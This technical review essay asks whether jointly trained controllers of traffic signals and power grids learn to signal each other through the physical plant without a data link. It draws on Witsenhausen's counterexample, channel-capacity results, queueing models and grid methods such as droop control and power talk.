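# Implicit signaling between jointly trained controllers of traffic signals and power networks

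## What the controllers observe and what counts as signaling

Implicit signaling means passing information through ordinary actions instead of messages. It could arise between automatic controllers that learn at the same time to run one physical system, such as a road network or an electricity network. Control engineers call that system the plant, and the quantities that describe it at a given moment (queue lengths, voltages, the charge of a battery) its state. Each controller's actions change the state, and the others measure some of that change. For example, a longer green light at one intersection alters the sensor readings at the next. It is still an open question, with little direct evidence, whether controllers trained together learn to use such changes as information about one another, and whether any learn to act in order to inform the others.

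### A traffic signal, an inverter and a battery

A traffic-signal controller usually runs one intersection. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a typical controller, which observes queue lengths, vehicle arrivals and waiting times on its own approaches, and possibly the current light settings of neighboring intersections. It chooses or times a phase, a set of movements that can cross the intersection together without conflict. The controllers in *CROSS* (2026) pick from a list of collision-free phases without following a fixed cycle, and can skip unnecessary phases.

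The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and for traffic signals it usually penalizes congestion. Designs differ in which congestion they count. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) rewards each intersection for low "pressure", a measure of the imbalance between vehicles on its incoming and outgoing lanes. *CoordLight* (2026) uses minus the total queue on incoming and outgoing lanes as the reward. One intersection's outgoing lanes are the next one's incoming lanes, so shorter queues at neighboring intersections directly increase a CoordLight controller's reward.

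In a power network, inverters connect solar panels to the grid and can help hold the voltage steady. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces an open test environment with 6 to 38 inverter controllers. Each controller observes the loads, solar output, voltages and previous inverter settings in its region. It then sets its inverter's reactive power, which does no net work but raises or lowers the voltage. The setting is a fraction *a* of the capacity that the solar output leaves free, *q* = *a*√(*s*² − *p*²), where *s* is the inverter's maximum apparent power and *p* is the active power from the panels. The range of available settings is therefore narrowest when the sun is strongest. All the controllers share one reward, which falls when voltages stray from their reference value (the usual tolerance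 is 5% either way) and falls slightly with each unit of reactive power they use.

A battery controller sets charging and discharging power. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025), the controller observes voltage and state of charge, and it loses reward for voltages outside the limits and for the power it uses to correct them. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) adds electricity price and demand to the observations, and the cost of purchased energy to the reward.

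These devices affect one another whether or not anyone designed them to. Wang and colleagues note that the voltage at each node of a distribution network depends on the power at all the other nodes, though less on those farther away.

### Learning with a partial view

In reinforcement learning, a controller (an "agent") learns by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network today, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent tries actions, normally in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward those that led to more reward over time. Later rewards typically count somewhat less than immediate ones.

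None of the controllers above sees the whole plant. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it for two agents as

M = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

S is the set of states of the plant, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions available to each agent. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both agents' actions. R is the reward, a single number for the team. Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of observations each agent can receive, O gives the probability of each pair of observations, and T is the number of steps. A solution is a pair of policies, one per agent, and each policy may depend only on what its agent has observed so far.

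A single reading often leaves the state ambiguous, but a sequence of readings can settle it. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. For example, the history of how a queue of eight cars formed may carry traces of another controller's actions that the current count doesn't show.

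Many traffic designs fit the Dec-POMDP model only loosely, because they give each intersection its own reward, while a Dec-POMDP has a single reward shared by all agents. Strictly, these designs are partially observable stochastic games, a wider class that includes Dec-POMDPs. Separate rewards can weaken the incentive to signal, because an agent gains from informing another only if the other's better response increases the first agent's reward, and a purely local reward may increase very little.

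There are three usual ways to arrange the training.

Central training with central execution treats the whole network as one agent, so every action can depend on all the observations. However, the number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of intersections. If each of *M* intersections can lengthen, shorten or keep its current green time, there are 3 to the power *M* joint choices, or about 3.5 billion for 20 intersections. *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) avoids this by adjusting one intersection at a time, which leaves 3 × *M* choices, or 60 for 20 intersections. Implicit signaling has no role under central execution, because every part of the controller has access to the same observations.

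Centralized training with decentralized execution is the most common arrangement, according to Amato. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the full state and the other agents' policies. In operation, each agent acts only on its own observations. The agents can therefore adapt closely to one another in the simulator and then run with no communication link between them.

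In fully decentralized training, each agent learns separately, with no central collection of data. The intersections in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* learn this way, each with its own network and reward. Agents described as decentralized may still communicate during training, however. Those that Ding and Pournaras describe exchange learned network parameters with their neighbors, and Amato would count at least some such exchanges, such as agents sharing one network, as central training.

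These labels do not determine whether controllers are trained jointly, meaning that they learn at the same time in the same simulated plant. Agents with separate learning algorithms still train jointly if they share a simulator, because each one changes the experience the others learn from. The battery agents of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, each train alone on data from one smart meter. Each agent's training represents the rest of the grid as an equivalent circuit with one voltage source behind one impedance, which the meter estimates from two successive readings of voltage and current. The neighbors' actions affect the agent only through those two values. Because the agents could not adapt to each other during training, Liu and colleagues had to add a coordination step that trims their actions online, since batteries charging or discharging at the same moment could push the voltage out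 of bounds.

### From physical interaction to signaling

In one example, two intersections on the same road, West and East, have no data link. Their only connection is the cars that leave West and reach East half a minute later. West also has private information from a side-street detector that East cannot observe.

Physical interaction is the lowest level of the scale. When West turns green, cars travel east and East's queue grows. This would happen even if both lights ran on timers. In the notation above, this effect is part of P, because East's next queue depends on both lights' actions. Goldman and Zilberstein say a problem has independent transitions when P splits into a separate factor for each agent, and two lights on a busy road don't meet that condition.

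State reading starts when East's policy uses the arriving cars as evidence about West. Suppose eight cars are waiting at East. If they trickled in over two minutes, few more may be on the way. If they arrived as a tight platoon, West has probably just turned green and more cars will follow. A policy that responds only to queue length treats the two cases alike. A policy that holds its green longer for the platoon is using the arrival pattern as information about West's phase, or about the side-street queue that led West to choose that phase. "Reading" means only that East's action depends on the pattern. West's policy can be the same as it would have been if East ran on a timer.

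Implicit signaling also requires that West learned its behavior partly because of how East responded to it. Suppose a crowd leaves a stadium by the side street, and West's detector registers it. West releases a small, tight group of cars ahead of the main flow, although this lengthens its own queues somewhat. In earlier training runs, East responded to such a group by clearing its approach, so the main flow passed without stopping and the team's reward rose. Training strengthened the early release partly for that reason. If East had ignored the pattern throughout training, the early release would only have lowered the reward, and training would probably have eliminated it. Testing this condition requires experiments on the policies themselves, because traffic recordings cannot establish how West's policy came about.

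Much behavior that looks coordinated does not require signaling. Under the reward in *CoordLight*, West loses reward whenever the queue on its outgoing lanes toward East is long. West may therefore learn to hold cars back at busy times because doing so shortens that queue. East need not infer anything from this, and West would benefit from holding cars back even if East ran on a timer.

The same scale applies to inverters, but it is harder to tell which inverter caused a physical effect. Cars take time to travel and arrive from a known direction, which makes their source easier to identify. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the power network settles well within one control step, so the next voltage reading combines the effects of every inverter and load.

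### Published definitions, and the trouble with intent

Multi-agent learning researchers mostly agree on what explicit communication is. In Amato's account, the agents have communication actions in addition to the ordinary actions of the task. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, show how this changes what an agent observes in a chase game with two pursuers. Without messages, a pursuer observes its own position, its partner's and the evader's. With explicit communication, it also observes a message that its partner chose to send one step earlier.

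Grupen and colleagues start from a definition of implicit communication by Breazeal and colleagues, who work on human-robot interaction: "conveying information that is inherent in behavior but which is not deliberately communicated". That definition depends on intent. Grupen and colleagues object that applying it to artificial agents means ascribing to them human-like mental states and the ability to reason about each other's mental states. They instead use the notion of an implicit signal, from De Greeff and Nolfi's work on evolved agents: a signal that an agent's physical position generates as the agent interacts with its environment. Teammates observe the signal passively, and no one has to determine what the agent meant.

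Other papers count deliberate signals as implicit communication. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024), agents "deliberately" take scouting actions, chosen because they have no effect or a uniform effect on the environment, and the paper calls this implicit because it uses no message channel. Grupen and colleagues would classify communication by gesture or action as non-verbal explicit communication, so whether the same behavior counts as implicit depends on the paper. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a survey of 29 publications, treats the ambiguity as a practical problem for the agents too, because they must learn to distinguish deliberate signals from other agents from states that arise normally during the task.

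Intent is a poor criterion for trained policies because there is no agreed place to look for it. A policy is a function from observations to actions, shaped by an optimizer to raise reward. Its weights don't label one green phase as meant for traffic and another as meant for the neighboring controller. The same action can also serve both purposes. Goldman and Zilberstein list three purposes that a single action may serve: gathering information, changing the environment and communicating indirectly.

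The position-based definition avoids this difficulty but is too broad for road and power networks. In traffic, it would make every queue an implicit signal, because every queue is a physical effect that some other controller observes. That would erase the difference between physical interaction and signaling. A criterion based on training keeps the difference without appealing to intent. Under this criterion, an action is implicit signaling if training favored it partly because another controller observes its effect and responds. This is harder to check than a controller's position.

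The standard model allows such behavior. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that where one agent's actions affect another's observations, the general control problem already includes deciding what to communicate and when. The best pair of policies for a Dec-POMDP will therefore signal through the plant wherever doing so increases the expected shared reward. Whether ordinary training finds those policies is an empirical question.

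Stigmergy is an older and broader idea. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in the 1950s for the way social insects coordinate through their surroundings. *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) breaks it into four components: a medium, a trace that an agent leaves in it, a condition and an action. The trace alters what other agents encounter, and their actions leave new traces. A termite colony can build a nest this way although no single termite understands the whole nest. In traffic, the street would be the medium and the queue the trace. Stigmergy covers both state reading and implicit signaling because it does not depend on why the trace is there. Unlike a street, the "digital pheromone" that Xu and colleagues give their agents is a medium the designers added for coordination.

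### What a ban on messages removes

A messaging ban is a rule or technical block that stops controllers from exchanging data but leaves them connected to the same plant. Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three ways agents can share information, and a ban removes only direct communication, in which agents send messages. It leaves indirect communication, in which one agent's actions affect what another observes, and common uncontrollable features, which both agents observe and neither can influence. In their example of such a feature, two robots might agree beforehand to meet at one place if it is sunny and at another if it rains. Two traffic lights that both switch to a wet-road program would similarly look coordinated even though no information had passed between them.

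The ban would also remove some inputs that designers list as observations. A traffic controller, for example, could no longer receive its neighbor's current phase over a data link. The ban would cover a digital pheromone map that several agents write to and read from, because the map is a data exchange despite its biological inspiration.

A ban that begins at deployment doesn't undo training. Policies keep whatever they learned in the simulator, including any dependence on how a particular neighbor shapes the traffic. It probably matters whether the controllers could exchange messages during training. Amato notes that if communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents should share all their observations at every step. Controllers that trained with such a channel would have had little to gain from signaling through cars or voltages, and less than controllers that trained without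 one.

Broadcasts by an operator are a borderline case. In the setup of Wang and colleagues, the network owner collects the measurements of a region and sends all of them to every inverter there. The inverters don't send messages to each other, but each receives data that the others' actions have affected. A system-wide indicator, such as a single figure for the balance of supply and demand that an operator publishes to all units, does the same in compressed form, and one simulation study of local energy markets relies on such indicators. Unlike the weather, this figure depends on the controllers' own actions, and unlike a voltage that each unit measures at its own terminals, it arrives as data. A ban on only messages between controllers would still allow the broadcast, while a ban on all incoming data would end it, so anyone who claims that controllers coordinate "without communication"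 has to specify which of the two they mean.

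## Theory: how a controlled system carries information and what it costs

Goldman and Zilberstein point out that the best policies will signal through the plant wherever this raises the shared reward. Hans Witsenhausen published a concrete example from control theory in 1968, a problem in which two controllers each take one action and the state is a single number. Later work has quantified how much information a plant can carry and how much the signaling reduces control performance.

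### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the LQG setting, a single controller acts on a linear plant with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and quadratic costs. The best rule is linear, with the action proportional to the controller's estimate of the state. Witsenhausen's counterexample shows that the best rule may not be linear when two controllers have different information.

The state starts at *x*₀, a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*₀. The first controller measures *x*₀ exactly and adds *u*₁, which makes the state *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. The second controller gets a noisy reading, *y* = *x*₁ + *z*, where *z* has variance 1. It subtracts *u*₂ and leaves *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂. Together they have to minimize the expected cost

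J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

So the first controller has perfect information but pays for every move, while the second moves for free but has a poor measurement.

If the first controller is linear, it can only multiply *x*₀ by a constant. Reducing the state to zero has a control cost of *k*²*σ*₀². Leaving the state unchanged has no control cost, but the second controller's estimate then has an error variance of *σ*₀²/(*σ*₀² + 1), which is close to 1 when *σ*₀ is large.

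A nonlinear first controller can do better by rounding the state to the nearest multiple of 10. If the state starts at 137.2, the first controller moves it to 140. The second controller, whose measurement is noisy, might read 141.1. Since the state can only be a multiple of 10, the second controller subtracts 140 and leaves exactly zero. It picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds 5, which happens less than once in a million draws.

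Rounding can reduce the cost more than a thousandfold. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) give the costs for *k* = 0.01 and *σ*₀ = 500. The best linear pair costs about 1, while rounding to marks 9.92 apart costs 8.894 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the first controller's pushes. They also prove that no strategy can cost less than 3.170 × 10⁻⁴ in this case, so simple rounding is within a factor of three of the best possible.

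The result is less extreme with the usual textbook parameters, *k* = 0.2 and *σ*₀ = 5. The best linear pair has a cost of about 0.96, while Witsenhausen's own strategy, which moves the state to +5 or −5 according to its sign, has a cost of about 0.40. Better strategies exist, but as of 2010 nobody had found the optimal one. Grover and colleagues note that discrete versions of the problem without the Gaussian assumption are NP-complete, so no efficient general method for solving them is known.

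Rounding the state from 137.2 to 140 requires effort from the first controller and moves the state farther from zero. It helps only because the second controller reads the result and responds. If training produced rounding for that reason, it would be implicit signaling in the sense used here.

*Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) uses the term "implicit communication" for two features of this problem. The plant is the channel, and it is also the source of the message, so one controller can change the message before the other reads it, unlike in ordinary messaging. Rounding the state both reveals it and makes it simpler to read. A traffic signal would do something similar if it released cars in groups of five, so that a downstream detector that sometimes misses a car could still recover the exact count.

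### Would a data link make this pointless?

At an MIT symposium in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether Witsenhausen's counterexample was relevant to real systems. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) set out his two objections and reply to them.

One objection to implicit signaling is that engineers can simply install a data link. Rotkowitz and Lall showed that with an extremely fast, perfectly reliable link of unlimited capacity, linear controllers are optimal again, both for Witsenhausen's problem and for a wider class. Earlier work by Ho and Chang points the same way. Grover and Sahai interpret it to mean that signaling through the plant has no advantage if a perfect link delivers information sooner than the plant does. The objection is strong for roads, where a radio message reaches the next intersection in well under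 a second and the cars take half a minute, so with a flawless link the cars' arrival would add no information. In a power network, a voltage change reaches the neighbors almost at once, but a controller that acts once a minute would receive information from either the link or the voltage in time.

Grover and Sahai answer that real links are never perfect, and that even a small imperfection makes controllers signal again. They cite Martins, who showed that in some cases nonlinear controllers that ignore the link beat linear controllers that use it. The linear controllers do worse because the first one sends a scaled copy of the state over the link. That copy mostly conveys the state's leading digits, which the second controller can already get from its own noisy reading.

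A better design uses the plant to carry the coarse value and the link to carry the digits that noise would hide. Suppose the marks are 10 units apart and we add a link that carries two bits, enough to name one of four colors. The marks can then be placed every 2.5 units and colored in rotation. The first controller sends the color, and the second picks the nearest mark of that color. Marks of the same color are still 10 units apart, so errors are as rare as before, but the pushes are a quarter of the size and their control cost is one-sixteenth as large. Grover and Sahai show that this kind of scheme can beat Martins's strategies by an arbitrarily large factor.

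Doyle's other objection was to how the problem measures cost. Rotkowitz had shown that linear controllers are also optimal under a worst-case measure, so controllers judged by that measure don't need to signal. The measure compares the size of the final error with the size of the disturbances and assumes nothing about either.

Grover and Sahai think this way of designing a controller is too pessimistic, because engineers usually know roughly how noisy their sensors are. Suppose the noise never exceeds a bound *a*. With marks 2*a* apart, the first controller never pushes farther than *a* and the second never picks the wrong mark, so the total cost is at most *k*²*a*². For uniform noise of variance 1, *a* is √3, so with *k* = 0.01 the cost is at most 0.0003, compared with roughly 1 for the best linear pair when *σ*₀ is large. Rounding's advantage can also be arbitrarily large when an adversary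 picks the noise within the bound.

I find the reply convincing on whether signaling can matter, but it doesn't establish how often it will.

The very large reductions in cost occur when moving the state adds little to the total and the starting state is very uncertain compared with the noise. If *k* is 1, so that moving the state costs as much as leaving an error of the same size, the bound on the cost of rounding under uniform noise is 3, while the cost of doing nothing is less than 1. Whether signaling would lower the total cost at a real intersection or inverter therefore depends on how much a small departure from ordinary control costs there.

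### How much a plant can carry

Witsenhausen's problem ends after two moves, but traffic signals and inverters act repeatedly, so the natural measure of the information their actions carry is a rate, in bits per action. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, work out this rate for a Markov decision process, which is a Dec-POMDP with a single controller that observes the full state.

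They treat the plant as a communication channel. The controller's action *X* is the input. The next state *S*⁺ is the output, which a receiver observes without observing the action itself. Wu and colleagues call this an action-state channel. Its capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through with a vanishing chance of error, is

C = max I(X; S⁺ | S)

The maximum is over policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state *S*. The quantity *I* is the average number of bits that an observer who knows the current state learns about the action from the next state. Codes for channels like this can in general use the whole history of states, but Wu and colleagues prove that a policy with no memory is enough to reach capacity.

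A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has a rate of zero, because an observer who has the state and the policy can predict the action. To send a message, the controller has to vary its actions within a state, and some of those actions will be worse for control.

Wu and colleagues calculate how much reward the controller must give up to send information by setting a floor *V* on the average reward. Let *w*(*s*, *x*) be the long-run share of time that the controller spends in state *s* taking action *x*. They choose these shares to maximize *I* while keeping the average reward, Σ *w*(*s*, *x*)*r*(*s*, *x*), at or above *V*. This problem is convex, so standard numerical methods solve it. The maximum, the capacity *C*(*V*), is a concave function of the floor, so lowering the floor from the highest achievable reward adds the most capacity at first.

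For example, suppose a controller has two settings, the better one earns 1 point per step and the worse one earns nothing, and the next state always reveals which it chose. If it uses the worse setting 1% of the time, it can send about 0.08 bits per step. At 10%, it gives up a tenth of the reward and can send 0.47 bits per step, almost half of the 1-bit maximum it reaches at 50%.

Capacity is a limit for infinitely long messages. To test what is practical, Wu and colleagues built Act2Comm, a pair of neural networks that hide a message in a controller's actions and recover it from the states. The training objective has one term for how accurately the decoder recovers the message and another for how closely the actions match those of a good control policy.

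In Lucky Wheel, a simple game with three states and two actions, a heavy weight on control made the network copy the best policy exactly, and the decoder then got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. In Catch the Ball, which has 27 states and three actions, the network sent one bit every five actions without error, while the reward fell about 10%, from 1.66 to 1.5. When Wu and colleagues allowed one wrong bit in 10,000, the reward at the same rate was 1.6. Adding randomness to the game lowered the rates.

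These messages were random bits unrelated to the game, and the training directly rewarded the networks for transmitting them. The experiments therefore show that learned policies can carry information with a modest loss in performance, but not that controllers would start signaling because it helps with their task.

The trade-off also applies only to information that good control doesn't already reveal. For example, if West's best action depends on its side-street detector, East can learn something about the side street from the arriving cars without any loss in control performance. Wu and colleagues' model leaves this out because the controller and the receiver observe the same state.

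### A leader with a hidden target

In a more recent model, the message does matter for the task. *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) considers two controllers that must steer a linear plant to a target state. Only the leader is given the target. The follower has no data link to the leader, but both observe the plant's state perfectly.

With a single number as the state, and each controller's input entering at full strength, the plant is

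xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + vₜ + qₜ + wₜ

Here *v* is the leader's input, *q* is the follower's, and *w* is random noise with variance *W*. The scheme repeats these steps:

1. Both controllers hold the same estimate of the target, which starts at zero.
2. Each applies the ordinary control input for that estimate. The leader adds a small extra term, proportional to the gap between the true target and the estimate and scaled to have variance *P*.
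3. Both observe the next state and subtract what the ordinary inputs would have produced. The remainder is the leader's extra term plus the noise.
4. Both use the remainder to update the estimate in the same way.

The leader can track the follower's estimate because it observes the same states and runs the same calculation. It can therefore signal only the remaining error instead of repeating the whole target at every step.

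Each round divides the variance of the follower's error by 1 + *P*/*W*. Cutting the variance of a Gaussian quantity by a factor of four is worth one bit, so the rate is

R = ½·log₂(1 + P/W) bits per step

If the signal has the same power as the noise, the rate is 0.5 bits per step, and the error variance halves at every step, falling about a thousandfold in 10 steps. If the signal has a tenth of the noise power, the rate is about 0.07 bits per step, and the same reduction takes about 73 steps. At this lower rate, a controller that acts once a minute would convey about 4 bits an hour, enough to pick out one of 16 possibilities.

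Under the formula, a signal can carry a message however faint it is, provided that the message stays the same for long enough. Faint signals would therefore suit slowly changing private information, such as a lane closure or a battery's reduced capacity, much better than a queue length that changes every few seconds.

Chen and Gündüz simulated the scheme with a four-dimensional state. In one set of simulations, the leader could reach any target alone, but the control cost was typically more than twice that with a perfect data link. Signaling through the plant brought the cost close to that of the perfect link. In another set, the leader could not directly control every part of the state. The pair never reached the target without communication, but with signaling the cost was again close to that of the perfect link.

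A simple rule that started with strong signals and faded them by 12% per step gave the follower an accurate estimate sooner than the optimized schedule did, but it disturbed the plant more and had a higher total cost. The simulated conditions were favorable, since the leader's signal under the simple rule began with ten times the variance of the noise. Chen and Gündüz leave open the case in which the two controllers have different noisy measurements, where the leader could no longer track the follower's estimate exactly.

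### Signaling between queues

*Signaling for Decentralized Routing in a Queueing Network* (Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2014) is the closest theory to traffic. It studies two service stations, each with its own queue and controller. Each controller observes only its own queue and the customers who arrive there, and at every step it may send one customer to the other station. Waiting customers incur a penalty that rises faster as a queue grows, so it is best to keep the two queues about equal.

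Sending a customer moves the queues toward balance if the sender's queue is longer. The other controller also learns from the sender's decision whether that queue is above some threshold (the sender sends the customer) or below it (the sender keeps the customer).

Ouyang and Teneketzis propose a policy that sets the threshold halfway between the longest and shortest queues still possible given all past routing decisions. Both controllers observe those decisions, so both can calculate the threshold without exchanging data.

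For example, suppose each queue could have anywhere from 0 to 8 customers and the threshold is 4. If neither controller sends anyone, both know that each queue has at most 3. One customer may then arrive or leave at each station, so the range becomes 0 to 4 and the new threshold is 2. If again neither controller sends anyone, each queue has at most one customer, so after two steps without any routing, each controller knows the length of the other's queue to within one customer.

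If both controllers send a customer, the two customers swap places and the queue lengths don't change. The only effect is to give both controllers evidence that both queues were at or above the threshold.

Ouyang and Teneketzis prove that this policy is optimal over any finite period if the queues start at the same length and both controllers are given that length. In that case, it performs as well as a central controller with all the information. From other starting points, it also achieves the lowest possible long-run average cost, provided that customers can be served faster than they arrive, the initial queues have a known upper limit, and the average cost without any routing is finite.

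Information about a queue justifies a higher expected cost only if a later decision will depend on it, so the policy can do worse when there is no later decision. Ouyang and Teneketzis give an example with a single routing decision, where one queue starts with 3 customers and the other has either 1 (with 90% probability) or 5. The halfway threshold gives an expected cost of 8.48, while a rule that compares each queue with the expected length of the other gives 8.28.

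In this model, unlike Chen and Gündüz's, the signal and the useful action are largely the same. Sending customers away helps a controller with a long queue even if the other station does not use the information. That makes the behavior easier to learn but harder to classify as signaling, since training might favor it only because it balances the queues.

Unlike customers in the queueing model, cars on a one-way link can't be sent back, and a green light releases a group of them instead of one. More importantly, each controller in the queueing model can always detect whether the other sent it a customer, but an empty approach at an intersection could mean either that the upstream light is red or that nobody is driving there.

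### What joint training could supply

All of these results rely on a shared convention. The second controller in Witsenhausen's problem must know the positions of the marks, Chen and Gündüz's follower must know the leader's formula, and the two queue controllers must use the same threshold rule. This is the assumption that joint training could most plausibly satisfy. Two policies that adapt to each other in the same simulator can develop a convention without anyone specifying it, although it may work only between those two policies.

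It is less clear that training would find a useful code. In Witsenhausen's problem with *k* = 0.01, for example, the linear pair of controllers has a cost of about 1. If only the first controller rounds, to marks 9.92 apart, its rounding adds 0.0008 to the cost and brings no benefit, because the second controller still acts on its noisy reading without rounding it. If only the second controller rounds, the cost rises to about 9, because the state usually lies between the marks. If both round, the cost falls to about 0.0009. An algorithm that improves one policy at a time would reject either change on its own.

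Smaller, simultaneous changes to both controllers might still lead to a signaling code. Grover and colleagues mention a neural-network search by Baglietto and colleagues that produced piecewise linear strategies for this problem, which inspired some of the best later stepped strategies. So optimization can find such codes in a problem with two controllers and one number. The other results offer less support, because Act2Comm had an explicit reward for decoding, and where Chen and Gündüz used reinforcement learning, it set only the signal's strength within a code they had already designed.

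Training can improve the quality of the observations least. Chen and Gündüz's follower observes the state perfectly and faces only random noise. An inverter's voltage reading also changes with loads, clouds and other inverters, all of which add to *W*. A policy with memory could learn to predict its partners' routine adjustments and respond to what remains, much as the follower does with a formula. It could not predict load changes such as a neighbor switching on an oven.

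## Grid equipment designed to signal through voltage and frequency

Electrical engineers use voltage and frequency to coordinate equipment that has no data link. Some devices only react to a shared voltage or frequency, while others use it to send data bit by bit. In both cases, engineers decided in advance what a given reading would mean, whereas jointly trained controllers would have to develop that convention themselves.

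### Droop control

Many of these methods build on droop control, a local rule by which a unit lowers its voltage or frequency as its output rises. It is common in microgrids, small networks that can run separately from the main grid. In a direct-current (DC) microgrid, electronic converters connect the solar panels, batteries and generators to a shared conductor called the bus. Lu, Guerrero and colleagues (2013), in *An improved droop control method for dc microgrids*, describe droop as the basic way to share the load current among converters. Each converter follows the rule

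v = x − r·i

where *v* is its output voltage and *i* its output current. The reference voltage *x* is the output voltage at zero current. The "virtual resistance" *r* exists only in software, but it makes the converter behave as if a real resistor stood between it and the bus.

Two converters with the same settings divide the load equally. If one supplies more current, its voltage falls and the other takes over part of the load. A converter that can supply twice as much current usually gets half the virtual resistance, so that it carries twice as much of the load.

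In an alternating-current (AC) microgrid, inverters can apply the same rule to frequency. *FMI Compliant Approach to Investigate the Impact of Communication to Islanded Microgrid* (2017) describes how this lets them share power without communication. Frequency settles at the same value throughout a small AC network, so all the inverters measure the same frequency. DC voltage varies along the wires, which makes the sharing less exact.

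Droop control on its own is a physical interaction, because each converter responds to its own output and needs no information about which other unit or load caused a change.

### Bus signaling and frequency shifting

Bus signaling assigns meanings to ranges of voltage. Each converter monitors the voltage at its own terminals and takes a preset action when the voltage crosses a threshold. *Decentralized DC MicroGrid Monitoring and Optimization via Primary Control Perturbations* (Angjelichinoski, Scaglione and colleagues, 2017) reports that DC systems tolerate voltage variations of up to 10%, which leaves room for several ranges.

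Suppose a 400 V bus has thresholds at 390 and 410 V. While the voltage is between them, a battery balances supply and demand. If the battery fills up, it stops absorbing the surplus, the voltage rises above 410 V and the solar converters cut their output. If the battery runs low, the voltage falls below 390 V and a generator starts. *Coordinated Control Based on Bus-Signaling and Virtual Inertia for Islanded DC Microgrids* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2015) similarly uses bus signaling to keep batteries from overcharging or discharging too far.

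The generator in this example cannot distinguish an empty battery from a heavy load, but the bus needs more power in either case. Bus signaling works well when one response suits every likely cause of a reading. Angjelichinoski and colleagues note that the method performs well with predictable loads but not in large, changing microgrids, and that it supports only a limited range of tasks.

Frequency shifting is a similar method for off-grid AC systems. In an off-grid house, a battery inverter typically generates the AC waveform, so it can set the frequency that solar inverters on the same wiring follow. When the battery is nearly full and the panels produce more than the house uses, the battery inverter raises the frequency, and the solar inverters respond by reducing their output.

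Suppose the solar inverters start reducing power at 51 Hz and stop producing it at 52 Hz. At 51.5 Hz, they produce half their maximum. The battery inverter can adjust the frequency until the incoming power matches what the battery can safely absorb.

This is the engineered method that most resembles the signaling that joint training might produce. The battery inverter has access to the battery's charge level, which the solar inverters can't measure, and it changes the frequency only because they will respond. However, engineers programmed both the frequency change and the response, so neither came from training.

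### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

A rise in frequency can trigger the same response even when no device has sent a signal. The continental European grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency rises when generation exceeds demand. Older German connection rules required small solar systems to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when solar power was scarce, but by 2011 a frequency rise on a sunny day could have disconnected a very large number of them almost at once.

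The frequency had already gone well above that threshold in November 2006, when a disturbance split the continental grid into three parts. In the northeastern part, which included some of Germany, the frequency reached about 51.4 Hz.

Grid operators in continental Europe jointly held about 3,000 MW of fast reserve for sudden imbalances. Germany's System Stability Ordinance of July 2012 required distribution grid operators to refit the roughly 315,000 existing solar systems larger than 10 kW, and required the systems' owners to cooperate. Even at 10 kW each, these systems would have totaled 3,150 MW, more than the reserve. If they had all disconnected in full sun, they could have turned an excess of power into a serious shortage.

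Newer German rules replaced the abrupt cutoff with a gradual reduction. Above 50.2 Hz, a solar inverter reduces its output by 40% for each additional hertz.

The danger of a mass disconnection was predicted from known inverter settings, without one having to happen first. The inverters would have disconnected at nearly the same time without communicating, because they all applied the same rule to the same reading. Learned controllers could also respond alike for this reason, especially if they share one policy.

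### How power talk sends data

Power talk uses small changes in droop settings to send arbitrary data over a DC bus. Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues (2015), in *Power Talk*, introduced it as a software change to existing converters that needs no separate modem. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The sender uses its normal settings, and the receiver records the resulting bus voltage as a threshold.
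2. The sender raises its reference voltage slightly to send a 1, or lowers it to send a 0.
3. After the bus settles, the receiver averages several voltage readings. It records a 1 if the average is above the threshold and a 0 if it is below.
4. The sender measures the same bus, so it can work out which bit the receiver recorded.

Take two converters, A and B, that feed a load of resistance *R* over wires with negligible resistance. Their settings determine the bus voltage:

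v = (x_A/r_A + x_B/r_B) / (1/r_A + 1/r_B + 1/R)

Suppose both references are 400 V, both virtual resistances are 1 Ω, and the load is 50 Ω. The bus then settles at 800/2.02, or about 396.0 V. If A raises its reference by 1 V, the bus rises by about 0.50 V.

Suppose A keeps its normal settings, but someone switches on more equipment, which lowers the load resistance from 50 to 45 Ω. This adds about 340 W of demand and lowers the bus voltage by about 0.44 V. If A raises its reference at the same time, the two effects nearly cancel, and the bus voltage ends up only 0.06 V above its starting value. If the load resistance falls to 44 Ω instead, the voltage ends up slightly below the threshold, and B records a 0 when A sent a 1. The error then repeats for every 1 that A sends until the load changes again or B gets a new threshold.

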